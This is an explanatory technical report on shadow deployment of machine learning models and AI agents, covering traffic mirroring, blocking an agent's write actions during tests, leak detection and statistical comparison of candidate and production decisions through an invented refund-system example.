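# Shadow deployment of AI models, and why outputs that are not acted on are not real external effects

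## What a shadow deployment is

A shadow deployment is a test in which a new model processes a service's live requests while an existing system or person keeps making the decisions. The service sends each request to its current system and a copy to the new model. The customer gets the current system's answer. The service logs the new model's answer for engineers to read, but nobody acts on it. Software companies run these tests before they replace a model. Hospitals run a medical version called a silent trial, in which the people treating a patient cannot see the new model's predictions. Engineers also use the terms shadow mode, shadow testing and traffic mirroring.

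The *production system* is the model, ordinary program or person whose decisions currently take effect. The *candidate model* is the model being tested, which may later replace or assist the production system.

In a shadow deployment, a candidate model processes real inputs, and the service records its outputs without acting on them. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a tool for this. According to AWS's *Create a shadow test*, the production system receives and answers 100 percent of the requests, while the candidate gets copies of some percentage of them and its responses are not returned. AWS's *Shadow tests* says the operator can log the candidate's responses or discard them. If they are discarded, the operator can still measure how fast the candidate runs and how often it fails, which is all that some engineers want to know. Testing a model's judgement requires the log, because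 only the log shows what the candidate would have decided.

A shadow deployment doesn't act on the candidate's outputs even when the candidate is right. *From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (2026) describes a program that chooses which of several outside providers should handle a request. In shadow mode, the new version worked out which provider it would have picked, while the old version kept routing the traffic. During two incidents, the new version picked provider B while real requests kept going to provider A, which was in trouble. The engineers present these as sample records, not as a full experiment, but they show that the service gave up a possibly better decision in order to observe the candidate first.

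The production system need not be software. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a shadow run of a model that predicts who will become homeless. The researchers had the model list 100 people at risk as of 1 September 2022 and left the existing process for giving out rental assistance to decide who got help. Over the following year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. The existing process gave rental assistance to only 12 of the 100, so it and the model were picking different people.

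### One request, from arrival to log

The rest of this report uses an invented example. An online retailer has a system that approves or refuses refund requests. The retailer has trained a new model for the same job and wants to know whether it is fit to take over. To test the model, the retailer sends it copies of 10,000 live requests, while the existing system still decides every one.

For example, a customer might write that one side of her $60 headphones arrived dead and ask for a refund. The company's server sends her message to the production system and a copy to the candidate. The production system looks up the order, finds it recent enough, and approves the refund, and the payment software returns $60 to her card. The candidate reads the same message and order but misreads the date and refuses. Its refusal goes into the log next to the production system's approval, with the time and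 model version, and the customer doesn't know about it.

Inputs can be copied to the new model either in the application or in the network. *Deploying Machine Learning Models in Shadow Mode* (2019), a practitioner's guide, describes a simple change to the application's code that passes each input to both models and returns only the current model's output. Alternatively, the network equipment in front of the application can duplicate the traffic, so the application doesn't have to change. Where speed matters, the guide recommends running the new model separately from the main request, so that the customer doesn't have to wait for it if it is slow.

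A crash in the candidate should not affect her either. ezrules' *Shadow Deployment* explains that ezrules, a program that applies decision rules to incoming events, suppresses any error on the shadow side. This leaves gaps in the log, because the program stores no shadow result for an event that lacks a field the candidate rule needs. The refund company could therefore copy 10,000 requests and find fewer than 10,000 candidate decisions. The missing ones would probably not be a random sample, since unusual requests are the most likely to cause errors.

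### How it differs from its neighbours

Several other practices resemble shadow deployment. Two questions are enough to tell most of them apart.

| Practice | Are the inputs live? | Can the output change what happens? |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow deployment | Yes, copied as they arrive | No, it goes to a log |
| Offline testing | No, a stored set of test cases | No |
| Replay | No, real inputs from the past | No |
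| Staging environment | Usually not | Only inside the imitation |
| Advisory use | Yes | Yes, through the person who reads it |
| Canary release | Yes, a small share of them | Yes, for that share |
| A/B test | Yes, from one group of users | Yes, for that group |

**Offline testing** scores a candidate on a stored set of cases, usually with known answers, before the candidate is connected to the live service. It can miss faults in the service itself. *Harbormaster* (2026), a paper on detecting abnormal ship movements, includes a drill with a bug in the code that encoded the candidate's inputs on the live side. On the stored cases, the candidate's AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks true cases above false ones, was 1.0000, the highest possible. The shadow comparison then failed the candidate because the average difference in scores was 0.6056, above the limit of 0.05. All the data were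 synthetic, and the researchers had built the stored test to guarantee a good score. The drill shows that a bug of this kind can pass offline testing and fail a shadow comparison, but not how common such bugs are.

**A staging environment** is a private imitation of the live service, and practical limits keep it from matching exactly. *Deploying Machine Learning Models in Shadow Mode* lists some of these limits: privacy law restricts the copying of customer data, few companies will pay for as many machines in staging as in production, and realistic traffic is hard to fake. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports an experiment on upgrades to the software of embodied agents (robots and similar machines). Of the faults the researchers detected, testing in a sandbox (an isolated environment) found 60 percent, and the shadow stage found the other 40 percent. Faults in how the software retried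 a failed step appeared only with live timing, so the sandbox found none of them. Some other kinds of fault showed up fully in the sandbox, so the split would be different for a system with a different mix of faults.

**Replay** runs the candidate on stored past inputs. It is worth distinguishing from a shadow deployment because stored inputs become outdated, although Google's guide to deployment strategies counts replaying captured traffic as a form of shadow testing. According to the ezrules documentation, data quality changes, seasonal patterns shift, new types of transaction appear, and upstream systems start encoding fields differently. The refund company could replay last year's requests in an afternoon and learn a good deal, but none of them would concern a product it launched last week. An advantage of replay is that the company may already know how last year's cases turned out. ezrules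 recommends replay first, to see whether a change is reasonable, and then a shadow run.

**Advisory use** is the practice people most easily mistake for a shadow deployment, because in both cases someone other than the model makes the decision. The difference is who sees the output and when. If a refund clerk has the candidate model's verdict on her screen while she decides, the run is no longer a shadow deployment, because the verdict can sway her even though she may ignore it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) makes this distinction for large language models. In a shadow deployment, the model runs beside the existing workflow and nobody initially acts on its recorded outputs. For features that directly influence what users do, such as suggested configuration changes, the paper proposes limited rollouts with close monitoring and stopping criteria set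 in advance.

**Canary releases and A/B tests** both let the candidate's output reach real users. In a canary release, as Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it, engineers put a change into only part of a service for a limited time and evaluate how it does there. If the refund company let the candidate decide 1 percent of its 10,000 requests, the candidate's output would determine whether 100 customers got their money. Google regards canarying as effectively a kind of A/B testing, and the two work similarly, but their purposes differ. According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), teams use a canary to compare quality, speed and cost on a small fraction of traffic, and an A/B test to measure effects on the business.

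In practice, companies combine these methods. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes one such sequence. Engineers test a model against historical data, run it in shadow if it serves live predictions, and then release it to a small share of traffic, which they increase if nothing breaks. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) also describes shadow deployment as the usual first step of deployment, but it allows a switch to production afterwards without a canary stage.

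### From dark launches to machine learning

Shadow deployment came to machine learning from ordinary software engineering, where the first concern was server load. Facebook (2008) described how it prepared to switch on a chat service for 70 million users practically overnight. Before the launch, Facebook's pages connected to the chat servers, queried which friends were online and simulated sending messages, without showing any of this on the screen. Facebook called this a "dark launch". It was only partly a shadow deployment in the present sense, because real users' page loads triggered simulated messages, and the engineers were measuring server load rather than the quality of any decision.

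Copying whole requests brought the practice closer to its modern form. *Canarying Releases* calls this "traffic teeing." The production system serves the users, while a second system processes copies of the same requests. Engineers may compare the two sets of responses before the second system's are discarded. *Dark Launching* (2020), an entry on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, describes a similar check for rewritten code, in which the old and new versions both run and only one answer goes back to the user.

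With machine learning, the emphasis moved from testing load to checking correctness. A model given the wrong input tends to return a plausible number instead of failing visibly, as a broken program often does. *Deploying Machine Learning Models in Shadow Mode* describes an invented bank whose new credit model receives an outdated version of the input that separates student loan payments from other spending. Some applicants get slightly worse scores and slightly more expensive loans. Nothing alerts the bank, and it has issued thousands of loans by the time somebody finds the mistake three months later. A shadow run would have given the bank a chance to find the mistake without affecting any borrower, provided that somebody checked the logged inputs and predictions.

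Large companies then built shadowing into their standard tools. *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* describes how Uber added it to the company's prediction service as "auto-shadow" after engineers noticed that teams kept using it as a stage of model rollout. On 30 November 2022, AWS announced a ready-made version in *Introducing Amazon SageMaker support for shadow testing*, arguing that a team could otherwise spend several weeks building its own. By October 2025, Uber reported shadow testing in more than 75 percent of its critical online uses of machine learning. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* notes that teams now put prompts, the written instructions given to a language model, through the same stages as models.

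The older name, "dark launch", has caused some confusion. *Deploying Machine Learning Models in Shadow Mode* treats it as Google's term for shadow mode. *Dark Launching* defines it nearly as narrowly, but reports that people also use it for canary releases. An article from Tech.co, a technology news site, uses it for features that companies release to a small set of users without publicity. In a forum thread, *Shadow mode deployment vs "dark launch"*, one participant had seen certain companies use it for an unannounced product that every user could access. In these looser senses the new system's output does reach people, so anyone who reads that a company "dark launched" a model still has to find out whether users could use it.

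### Authority, tool calls, reading and writing

A model has *authority* when its output takes effect without another party deciding the matter again. The refund company's production system has authority because its "approve" sends money. The candidate's "approve" is a *non-authoritative output* because the surrounding software will not carry it out. A model that advises a clerk on screen has no authority either, although it may have plenty of influence. Authority depends on how a company connects a model to everything else, so the same model would gain authority, without any change to the model itself, if an engineer linked its output to the payment software.

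A model that only approves or refuses has one link between its output and any action, but an AI agent has many. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* defines an agent as a system that can plan, decide and act independently towards a goal, within limits that people set. The language model at its centre produces text. To do anything else it relies on *tools*, which OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes as extending an agent's capabilities through the interfaces of other software. In a *tool call*, the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as the name of a refund function with an order number and the sum of $60. The call is only text until the surrounding software recognises the format and runs the function.

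Some tools only fetch information (a read), while others change something (a write). OpenAI's guide makes roughly this division between *data* tools, which query a database or search the web, and *action* tools, which send an email or update a customer's record. For the refund candidate, looking up the order is a read and issuing the refund is a write.

Software that runs agents can grant the two kinds of access separately. *Agentao* (2026) describes a system with graded permission modes. Its read-only mode allows safe reading and search but blocks every tool that could change something. A "workspace-write" mode allows controlled edits to a project's files, requires approval for broad network actions and blocks destructive commands. A "plan" mode, meant for deliberation without side effects, blocks writes to files and to the agent's own memory.

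In a shadow deployment, the candidate model needs to read the same records as the production system to make realistic decisions, but it must not be able to carry them out. Without the order record, the refund model would be judging a different and harder case than the production system. But if the company gave the candidate a working refund tool, a customer whose request both systems approved could be refunded twice.

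## How a shadow model is kept from acting

A shadow deployment has to keep the candidate model's answers from reaching customers and prevent the model from changing real records while it works. Standard serving software withholds the answers, but protecting the records is mostly up to the company running the test. This is much harder with an agent than with a model that only approves or refuses requests.

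### Copying the request and dropping the answer

Engineers often copy requests with a proxy, a program that sits in front of a service and forwards each incoming request to the right machine. Istio is a system for managing traffic between programs. Its documentation page *Mirroring* describes a rule that sends all requests to version 1 of a service and copies a chosen percentage of them to version 2. Istio discards version 2's responses.

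The proxy copies requests asynchronously, meaning that it doesn't wait for the candidate. Envoy, a widely used proxy, returns the production system's response whether or not the candidate has finished, a method that Envoy's *HTTP route components (proto)* describes as "fire and forget." According to Envoy's *Route mirroring policies*, delays and faults in the candidate don't affect the response the customer gets.

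The proxy discards the candidate's response, so either the candidate's own service or the serving software has to log each decision. According to AWS's *Minimize the production impact of ML model updates*, AWS discards the responses if the operator leaves the logging setting blank.

Copies of requests can also be lost. Together AI, which hosts language models for other companies, warns in *Shadow experiments* that it sends copies even while the candidate's machines are still starting up. Those copies are lost, and the failures appear only in the candidate's own statistics. Seldon's *Ambassador Shadow*, a worked example for another serving tool, checks the copying by sending ten requests after the shadow is switched on and counting the lines in each log. The candidate's log has 10 lines and the production log has 11, because production had already answered one request before the shadow was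 switched on.

### Separate machines, credentials and logs

AWS runs the candidate on separate machines from production and scales them independently, so a slow candidate doesn't use up production's processors. The candidate should also have its own *credentials*, which a program uses to identify itself to a database or payment service and which determine what it may do there. These should let the candidate read what it needs and write only to its own log.

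Serving software doesn't guarantee that a shadow model can't act. In the sample code of AWS's *Testing models with shadow variants*, the engineer sets a role, or bundle of permissions, for each model separately, but the sample uses the same role for both. A team that copies the sample unchanged gives the shadow model every permission that the production model has.

Some teams rely on a switch in the program instead. *Shadow Mode and Canary Deployment for ML Models*, an engineering handbook, shows code that skips the database write if a setting called SHADOW_MODE is on. The setting is off by default in the sample, so forgetting to turn it on enables the writes. The switch also protects only the parts of the program where an engineer remembered to check it. According to the handbook, the switch isn't enough when the candidate shares other services with production, and a separate deployment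 with isolated dependencies is safer. If the candidate's credentials don't allow writes, a write that an engineer forgot to block, such as a payment, fails with an error.

To compare the two systems, the company must match each candidate decision with the production decision on the same request. Companies usually do this by giving each request an identifier that both systems log. In Istio's example, requests already carry a trace identifier in their headers, the lines of technical information sent along with a message. Matching by customer and time is riskier, because if a customer asks for two refunds within an hour, the candidate's decision on one may be matched with production's decision on the other.

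The team should also count the unmatched records. The handbook's sample code for a similar job, matching predictions to later outcomes, mistakenly deletes the unmatched rows before calculating the match rate. It then divides the number of remaining rows by itself, so the result is always 100 percent.

### Why an agent needs more than mirroring

A classifier is a model that picks one of a few labels. Its output does nothing until another program reads it, so mirroring is most of what is needed to keep the candidate harmless.

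An agent acts through tool calls as it works. It may make a dozen of them before it writes the reply that the proxy discards, and the proxy does nothing to stop those calls.

Suppose the refund company now uses an agent in production and wants to test a newer one. An engineer sends each message to both agents and gives them the same tools. The production agent looks up the headphones order and calls the refund tool, which returns $60 to the customer's card. The candidate then looks up the same order, calls the same tool and sends another $60. The proxy discards the candidate's confirmation message, so the customer receives $120 but only one confirmation. If both agents approved 6,000 of the 10,000 requests at an average of $60, the company would overpay by $360,000. In the blog post *The 7 Levels of AI Shadow Modes*, the developer Jallipalli warns of this fault using the same example of a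 refund tool, but doesn't report a case in which it happened.

The payment software might reject the duplicate, since many payment services detect a repeated request if both copies carry the same key. But this only works if the candidate requests the same refund. If it requested a partial refund of $45 instead, the software could treat that as a new payment.

Production can also interfere with the candidate. If the candidate reads the order after production has issued the refund, the order is already marked "refunded", and a sensible agent will decline to refund it again. The log then shows a disagreement that the test caused. To avoid this, the company can save what production read at each step and give the candidate the same information, or let the candidate read from a snapshot taken when the request arrived.

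*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) defines shadow mode for agents as running on real inputs with external writes and irreversible actions blocked. The company therefore needs to know which tools write. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that look after computer services, lists "which calls mutate state" among the questions to answer before giving an agent more authority. Answering that question is just as useful before a shadow run, because the company has to decide what will happen when the candidate calls one of those tools.

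### What to do at the first write

This decision matters in the headphones case, where both agents begin by reading the order, but at step two the candidate chooses to send a new pair instead of refunding the money.

| Step | Production agent | Candidate, if its tools worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the order | Reads the order |
| 2 | Refunds $60 | Orders a replacement pair |
| 3 | Checks that the refund went through | Looks up the delivery date |
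| 4 | Marks the case "refunded" | Marks the case "replaced" |
| 5 | Emails the customer about the refund | Emails the customer the delivery date |

The simplest option is for the software to log the attempted replacement order at step two and **stop the run**. The log is sound because the candidate was responding to the real order. But the company learns nothing about steps three to five, such as whether the candidate would have promised a delivery date that the warehouse couldn't meet. If an agent usually makes its first write early, most of its logs will be very short.

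To see more, the company can **return a stub**, a fixed fake reply. Jallipalli describes software that intercepts a call to the refund tool, logs it and returns "success", while calls that only read go to the real database. In the headphones case, the candidate gets a "success" for its replacement order and then looks the order up at step three. The database has no such order, but it does have a $60 refund that the candidate never made. The candidate might order the replacement again, apologise to the customer or give up, but whatever it does, it is responding to records that contradict its own history. Steps three to five are then weak evidence of how it would behave in production. A stub works well enough if nothing later in the run depends on the write.

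A more elaborate option is to **simulate the reply**, usually by having a second language model write what the tool would return. It might reply that order 8841 exists and will arrive on Thursday. OpenAI has built a tool simulator, which the section on replaying past conversations covers. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) shows that a language model can write realistic replies without access to the real system if it has examples and descriptions of the tools. Those replies are meant for training. In a shadow run they also need to be correct, because the team wants to know how the candidate would do in this particular shop.

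Language models have trouble simulating tool calls that change data. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 400 tool calls. Each model was given the tool's code and the state of the data before the call, and was asked to predict the tool's reply and the changes to the data. The models got the resulting data right 99 to 100 percent of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10 to 23 percent of the time when it changed something.

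Often the reply gave no hint of the error, so an agent using the simulator would carry on without noticing it. On calls that should have made at least three changes, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in 50 to 64 percent of the cases where they got the data wrong. These figures probably understate what the best current simulator could do, because a single wrong timestamp failed a prediction and the models ran with extended reasoning switched off. But the researchers supplied the correct data for every call, whereas in a five-step run an error at step two could carry over into step three.

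A simulated tool may also answer the same call differently each time. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) raises this problem and suggests storing earlier calls and replies for the simulator to use. The candidate would then get the reply "Thursday" every time it made the same call, but that reply could still be wrong, since the real warehouse might have no headphones.

With recorded replies from the real tools, nobody has to make replies up, but the recordings only cover calls that production made. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test for agents that use tools, works from recordings. A call with no match in the recording returns an error, and the test scores a new route as a failure. The designers accept this so that they can compare models fairly. In the headphones case, production never ordered a replacement, so the candidate would get an error at step two and fail for taking a different and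 perhaps better route.

The company can instead let the candidate **write to a copy of the data**. The copy then contains the replacement order, its stock count falls by one, and the candidate finds the order at step three. Jallipalli recommends giving each request a temporary database branch, which the candidate can change without touching the original. A database transaction also lets a program try out changes and cancel them, but *BranchBench* (2026) argues that transactions suit agents poorly, because a long transaction forces the database to keep old versions of records and doesn't provide separate, lasting branches. The same paper found transactions fast for a limited set of tasks, and a short refund case could well be one of them.

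A copy of the data covers only the company's own records, not the courier's booking system or the customer. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls an effect irreversible when the software running the agent can't restore the earlier situation by itself, and gives sending an email as an example. Similarly, *Atomix* (2026) says that an agent's abandoned plans can have outside effects that restoring a snapshot won't undo.

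The email at step five therefore needs separate treatment. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that can roll back local changes but holds outgoing messages and requests until it has checked them for release. In a shadow run, the held email is never released and goes into the log instead. The team can read what the candidate would have told the customer, but because she never receives the email, they can't find out that she wanted her money back and would have complained.

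The last option is to **reset the candidate to production's state after each step**. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training by trial and error, includes sample code for this pattern. At each step, the candidate receives the live system's measurements and proposes an action, but only the production controller acts. In the headphones case, the company would log the candidate's replacement order and then show it a history in which production had refunded $60. The candidate would then probably check the refund, close the case and email the customer, just as production did.

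The two agents would then agree on four steps out of five, even though the candidate, without the resets, would have sent headphones and no money. Each answer after a reset is good evidence of what the candidate would do in production's position, but poor evidence of where its own decisions would lead, because the reset removes the consequences of its mistakes. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its estimates from recorded runs, where an unchecked error could have changed the later actions.

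In a fully repeatable environment, it is possible to see where a different action would have led. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores the exact situation before a chosen step, swaps in a different action and lets the agent continue. Its software first repeats all the recorded actions and checks that every result matches the original byte for byte. It also runs a placebo, in which the agent restarts from the same point with its original action, because an agent may behave differently the second time for no particular reason. A live shop can't be restored so exactly, since stock and prices keep changing. A placebo is still useful there, because if two runs of the same candidate on the same data copy often differ at step two, a single difference from production doesn't mean much.

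The refund company could sensibly let the candidate work on a copy of the company's records, hold the candidate's emails unsent, and stop the run whenever the candidate needs an answer from outside. The log should mark where the candidate's situation diverged from the real one, so that readers place less confidence in the steps after that point.

### Leaks that remain

A candidate without a working refund tool can still affect the live service. The handbook gives the example of a shared cache, a store of recent results that programs keep to avoid repeating work. If the candidate updates a cache of product recommendations, customers may see the candidate's recommendations.

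Stored features are easier to overlook. These are inputs that the company calculates for its models, such as the number of refunds a customer has requested this month. If the shadow model's run also adds one to that number, a single request counts as two, and the production system may refuse the customer's next request as suspicious.

Notifications and queue messages need blocking as well. The candidate might alert a supervisor to a large refund, or put a message in a queue that another program reads and acts on.

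Separate machines don't remove all the extra load, because both agents may query the same order database. Together AI notes that each additional candidate in a test multiplies the number of copied requests, and that the copies from several tests add up. For language models, Jallipalli points out that copying every request also doubles the cost, and suggests copying mainly unusual requests. That saves money, but the results then don't show how the candidate would do on ordinary ones.

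Calls to outside services can cause trouble even when they only read data. A fraud-checking service might charge for each lookup, or treat repeated lookups of one customer as a warning sign. Mirroring the candidate's calls doesn't prevent this. For example, agentgateway, a program that handles agents' tool traffic, can copy tool requests to another server, but it still sends the original request to its usual destination. The company has to redirect or block the candidate's calls instead.

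Finally, the logs hold personal data. AWS's optional data capture can record the requests and responses of both models, so the customer's message may be stored in two more places. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, one advantage of shadow runs is that they can reveal patterns of privacy leakage in real work before those patterns do harm. But someone has to read the logs to find the patterns, so the company needs to limit who can read the logs and set a date for deleting them. A later section covers which of these leaks count as external effects.

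### Testing for leaks

Before any live traffic arrives, the team can use the candidate's credentials to attempt every write on its list, such as issuing a refund or updating a customer's record. Each attempt should fail. The team can also block all the candidate's network connections except those it needs for reading, and check the log of blocked connections for anything unexpected.

To test all the safeguards together, the team creates a fictitious customer and order, makes the candidate call every tool on them, and compares the payment records, outgoing emails, queues, caches and stored features before and after. Nothing outside the shadow storage should have changed. The candidate's log must also show that it attempted the writes, because a candidate that attempted none would pass the comparison even without safeguards.

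Some leaks only appear with real traffic, and a controlled comparison can find them. Together AI offers a sampling method that copies either all of a user's requests or none. The refund company could use it to shadow a randomly chosen half of its customers. Apart from chance, the two halves should have the same number of payments per approval, emails per request and refusal rate on later requests. If the shadowed customers get more refusals, the candidate is probably altering a stored feature. Sampling individual requests would blur this difference, because only some of a regular customer's requests would be copied.

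An overloaded database slows the service for everyone, so comparing customers won't reveal it. To detect the overload, the company can set the copying rate to zero in alternate hours and check whether production gets faster in those hours.

During the run, the company should match every payment to a logged production decision and halt the test as soon as one has no match, because switching the candidate off doesn't bring the money back. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that restoring an earlier configuration doesn't undo irreversible effects outside the system. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. It recommends linking every outside effect to the records that led to it. If each payment includes the request's identifier and the name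 of the agent that made it, the refund company can at least list the customers it paid twice.

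## How shadow outputs are compared with production behaviour

A shadow run gives the refund company a log of 10,000 requests with two decisions on each, one from production and one from the candidate. The easiest figure to calculate is the *agreement rate*, the share of requests on which the two decisions match. A rate of 95 percent means that the decisions differed on 500 requests. The company can't tell from this rate which system was right about those 500, or how often both were wrong about the other 9,500.

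The team should check the inputs before it compares any decisions. *Deploying Machine Learning Models in Shadow Mode* lists the raw data, the features calculated from them and the predictions as things to analyse. If a fault in the data supply left the candidate without an order date for 300 requests, its decisions on those requests are poor evidence of its judgement. The guide suggests that a few hours of data may be enough on a busy site, while a quiet service may need months, and that a fair comparison may have to cover both weekdays and weekends.

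### Three yardsticks

The company can score the candidate against production's decision, against an expert's judgement of the case, or against a fact that someone observes later.

Production's decision is available at once for every request and takes no extra work to collect. Scoring the candidate model against it shows how many customers would get a different answer if the company switched models. It doesn't show whether those answers would be better, because it counts every correction of a production mistake as an error. This is acceptable if the company has only rewritten the software and wants it to behave as before, but it is a poor way to judge a model that is meant to improve on the old one.

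An expert who reads the request and the order record can tell which decision followed the refund policy, so expert review can show that the candidate is better than production. The review takes staff time, and experts sometimes disagree. In *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of insurance claim decisions, two pairs of claims experts reviewed cases independently, and the members of each pair agreed about 91 percent of the time. The experts shouldn't know which system made which decision, since they may trust the one they are used to.

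Facts learned later can show that the expert was wrong, as well as the models. Suppose the customer returns the headphones and the warehouse finds that one side is dead. The company now knows the headphones were faulty, but that doesn't determine what it should have decided. If the return period had expired, a refusal was still right under the policy. These facts also take time to collect, and a customer whose request was refused in production will probably never send the headphones back. A later section covers the outcomes of decisions that nobody carried out.

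Medical laboratories have a similar problem when they compare a new test with an imperfect existing one. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, which compares two tests for respiratory viruses, sorts the results into four groups by which tests were positive, "without inferring clinical truth". *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* prefers the terms *positive agreement* and *negative agreement* because "sensitivity" and "specificity" could mislead readers when there is no reliable standard. For the refund company, positive agreement is the share of production's approvals that the candidate also approved, and negative agreement is the share of production's refusals that it also refused.

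### The 10,000 refunds after expert review

Suppose an expert reviews all 10,000 requests and marks each decision right or wrong.

| | Production right | Production wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate right | 9,000 | 300 | 9,300 |
| Candidate wrong | 200 | 500 | 700 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

Production was right on 9,000 + 200 = 9,200 requests, an accuracy of 92 percent. The candidate was right on 9,000 + 300 = 9,300, or 93 percent. They agreed on the 9,000 that both got right and the 500 that both got wrong, which gives the agreement rate of 95 percent.

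The 500 shared errors count as agreement only because a refund decision has two possible answers, so two wrong decisions on the same request must be the same. If the systems could also offer a replacement, one might wrongly refuse while the other wrongly sent new headphones. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) includes a similar table for a multiple-choice medical exam, comparing an official model with an unofficial reseller's version (a "shadow API", which is unrelated to shadow deployment). Of the 1,273 questions, both versions were right on 448, both were wrong on 184, only the official one was right on 619, and only the reseller's was right on 22. The paper reports a consistency of 49.65 percent, which is the share of questions in the first two groups. The two versions may have picked the same option less often than that, since two wrong answers to an exam question could differ.

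The candidate's lead of one percentage point could be luck. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, checks this by looking only at the cases that one system got right and the other got wrong. If the two systems were equally accurate, these 500 cases should split roughly 250 to 250. They split 300 to 200. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by the sum:

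(300 − 200)² / (300 + 200) = 10,000 / 500 = 20

If there were no real difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5 percent of the time and 20 about eight times in a million. The candidate is therefore almost certainly more accurate on requests like these, as the expert judges them. The 95 percent confidence interval for its lead is about 0.6 to 1.4 points. When the two disagreement groups together contain fewer than about 25 cases, the approximation behind the test becomes unreliable, and statisticians often use an exact version instead.

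The test works this well because both systems handled the same requests. *PEAR* (2026), which describes an automated way of improving an industrial search system, also uses such pairs when it replays old requests, but its live shadow stage compares separate, unmatched groups of requests. If the refund company did that with 10,000 requests in each group, the same accuracies of 92 and 93 percent would give a statistic of only about 7. The company would need nearly three times as many requests in each group to measure the lead as precisely as the paired comparison does.

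Random expert mistakes would shrink the measured lead but not reverse it, so they matter less here than the 9 percent disagreement in *InsClaimBench* might suggest. If the expert picked the wrong winner at random in 5 percent of the 500 disputed cases, the split would average 295 to 205. At 20 percent, which is possible because disputed cases tend to be hard, it would average 280 to 220. The lead could reverse if the expert consistently favoured one system's style of decision.

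McNemar's test also gives every error the same weight. A wrong approval costs the company $60, while a wrong refusal may drive a customer away, so the company should count the two kinds separately before deciding that 93 percent is better than 92.

### Reading only the disagreements

Reviewing all 10,000 cases is expensive, and McNemar's formula doesn't use the 9,500 agreements. The company could give the expert only the 500 disagreements. She would find the same 300 to 200 split, and the lead would still be 100 out of 10,000, or one percentage point.

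Suppose a reviewer reads only the 500 of 10,000 cases where the two systems disagree, and finds that production was right in 200 and the candidate in 300. She would not learn how accurate either system is. If both were right in all 9,500 unread cases, production would be 97 percent accurate and the candidate 98 percent. If both were wrong in 2,500 of those cases, the accuracies would be 72 and 73 percent. The disagreements she read would be the same either way.

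Some laboratories resolve disagreements with a further test. For four of the viruses, the respiratory study retested samples on which its two methods differed and took the majority result of the three methods as the reference. The microbiology review lists this "discrepant testing" as one way bias enters such studies. Retesting only the disagreements treats every agreement as correct, which in the refund case would raise both accuracies by five points. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* avoids this bias by investigating the discrepancies and reporting the findings without changing the original performance figures.

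Shared errors are common enough to matter. *CARF* (2026) used a language model to look for mistakes in human decisions about which scientific articles to include in a review. The researchers flagged an article for experts to reread when the model disagreed with the human, which happened for about 40 percent of the articles. This procedure flagged 11 of 14 known labelling errors and missed the other three because the model agreed with the human's wrong decision.

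Two language models may share even more errors than a model and a person do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier research finding that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If so, high agreement between two strong models is weaker evidence that both are right than it appears.

Shared errors can be estimated by also reading a random sample of the agreements. If the refund company's expert read 500 of the 9,500 agreements, she would expect to find about 26 shared errors, which scales up to roughly 500 in total, give or take about 190. The company would then know the accuracy of both systems to within about two percentage points after reading 1,000 cases instead of 10,000.

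Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, applied this method to a real workload by replaying past cases rather than running a live shadow. In production, the language model GPT-5.4-nano decided which caregivers a home-care agency should contact about an open shift. The candidate was a much smaller model trained on production's past decisions. On 880 held-out cases, it matched the recorded decision 91.3 percent of the time. A professional scheduler then judged all 77 disagreements and a sample of 115 agreements, without knowing which model had made which decision. In the disagreements, the scheduler sided with the candidate 48 times and with production 29 times.

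Weighting the sample back to the full 880 cases gave accuracies of 88.8 percent for the candidate and 86.6 percent for production. The 2.2-point gap can be calculated from the disagreements alone, because the candidate was right on 48 of them and production on 29, a difference of 19 cases, or 2.2 percent of 880. The sampled agreements were needed to estimate each model's accuracy. They imply that both models were wrong on about 70 cases, nearly as many as the 77 on which they disagreed.

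Measured against production's recorded decisions, the candidate seemed to approve unsuitable caregivers about as often as production did when Wang ran it again. But the candidate approved 27.3 percent of the caregivers the scheduler would have rejected, while production approved 19.9 percent. The candidate was more accurate overall because it wrongly rejected far fewer people, 2.4 percent against 9.8 percent. An agency that cares most about keeping unsuitable caregivers off the list might still prefer production. One scheduler provided all of these labels, so they also reflect that person's habits.

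### Agreement by chance

A candidate model can often agree with production by chance. Suppose production approves 95 percent of requests, and the candidate is a broken program that ignores the request and approves 95 percent at random. Both approve 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent of requests and both refuse 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent, so they agree on 90.5 percent.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this. In the notation of Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, it is

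κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of cases on which the two deciders agreed, and p_e is the share on which chance alone would make them agree, given how often each uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The broken program would score about 0.

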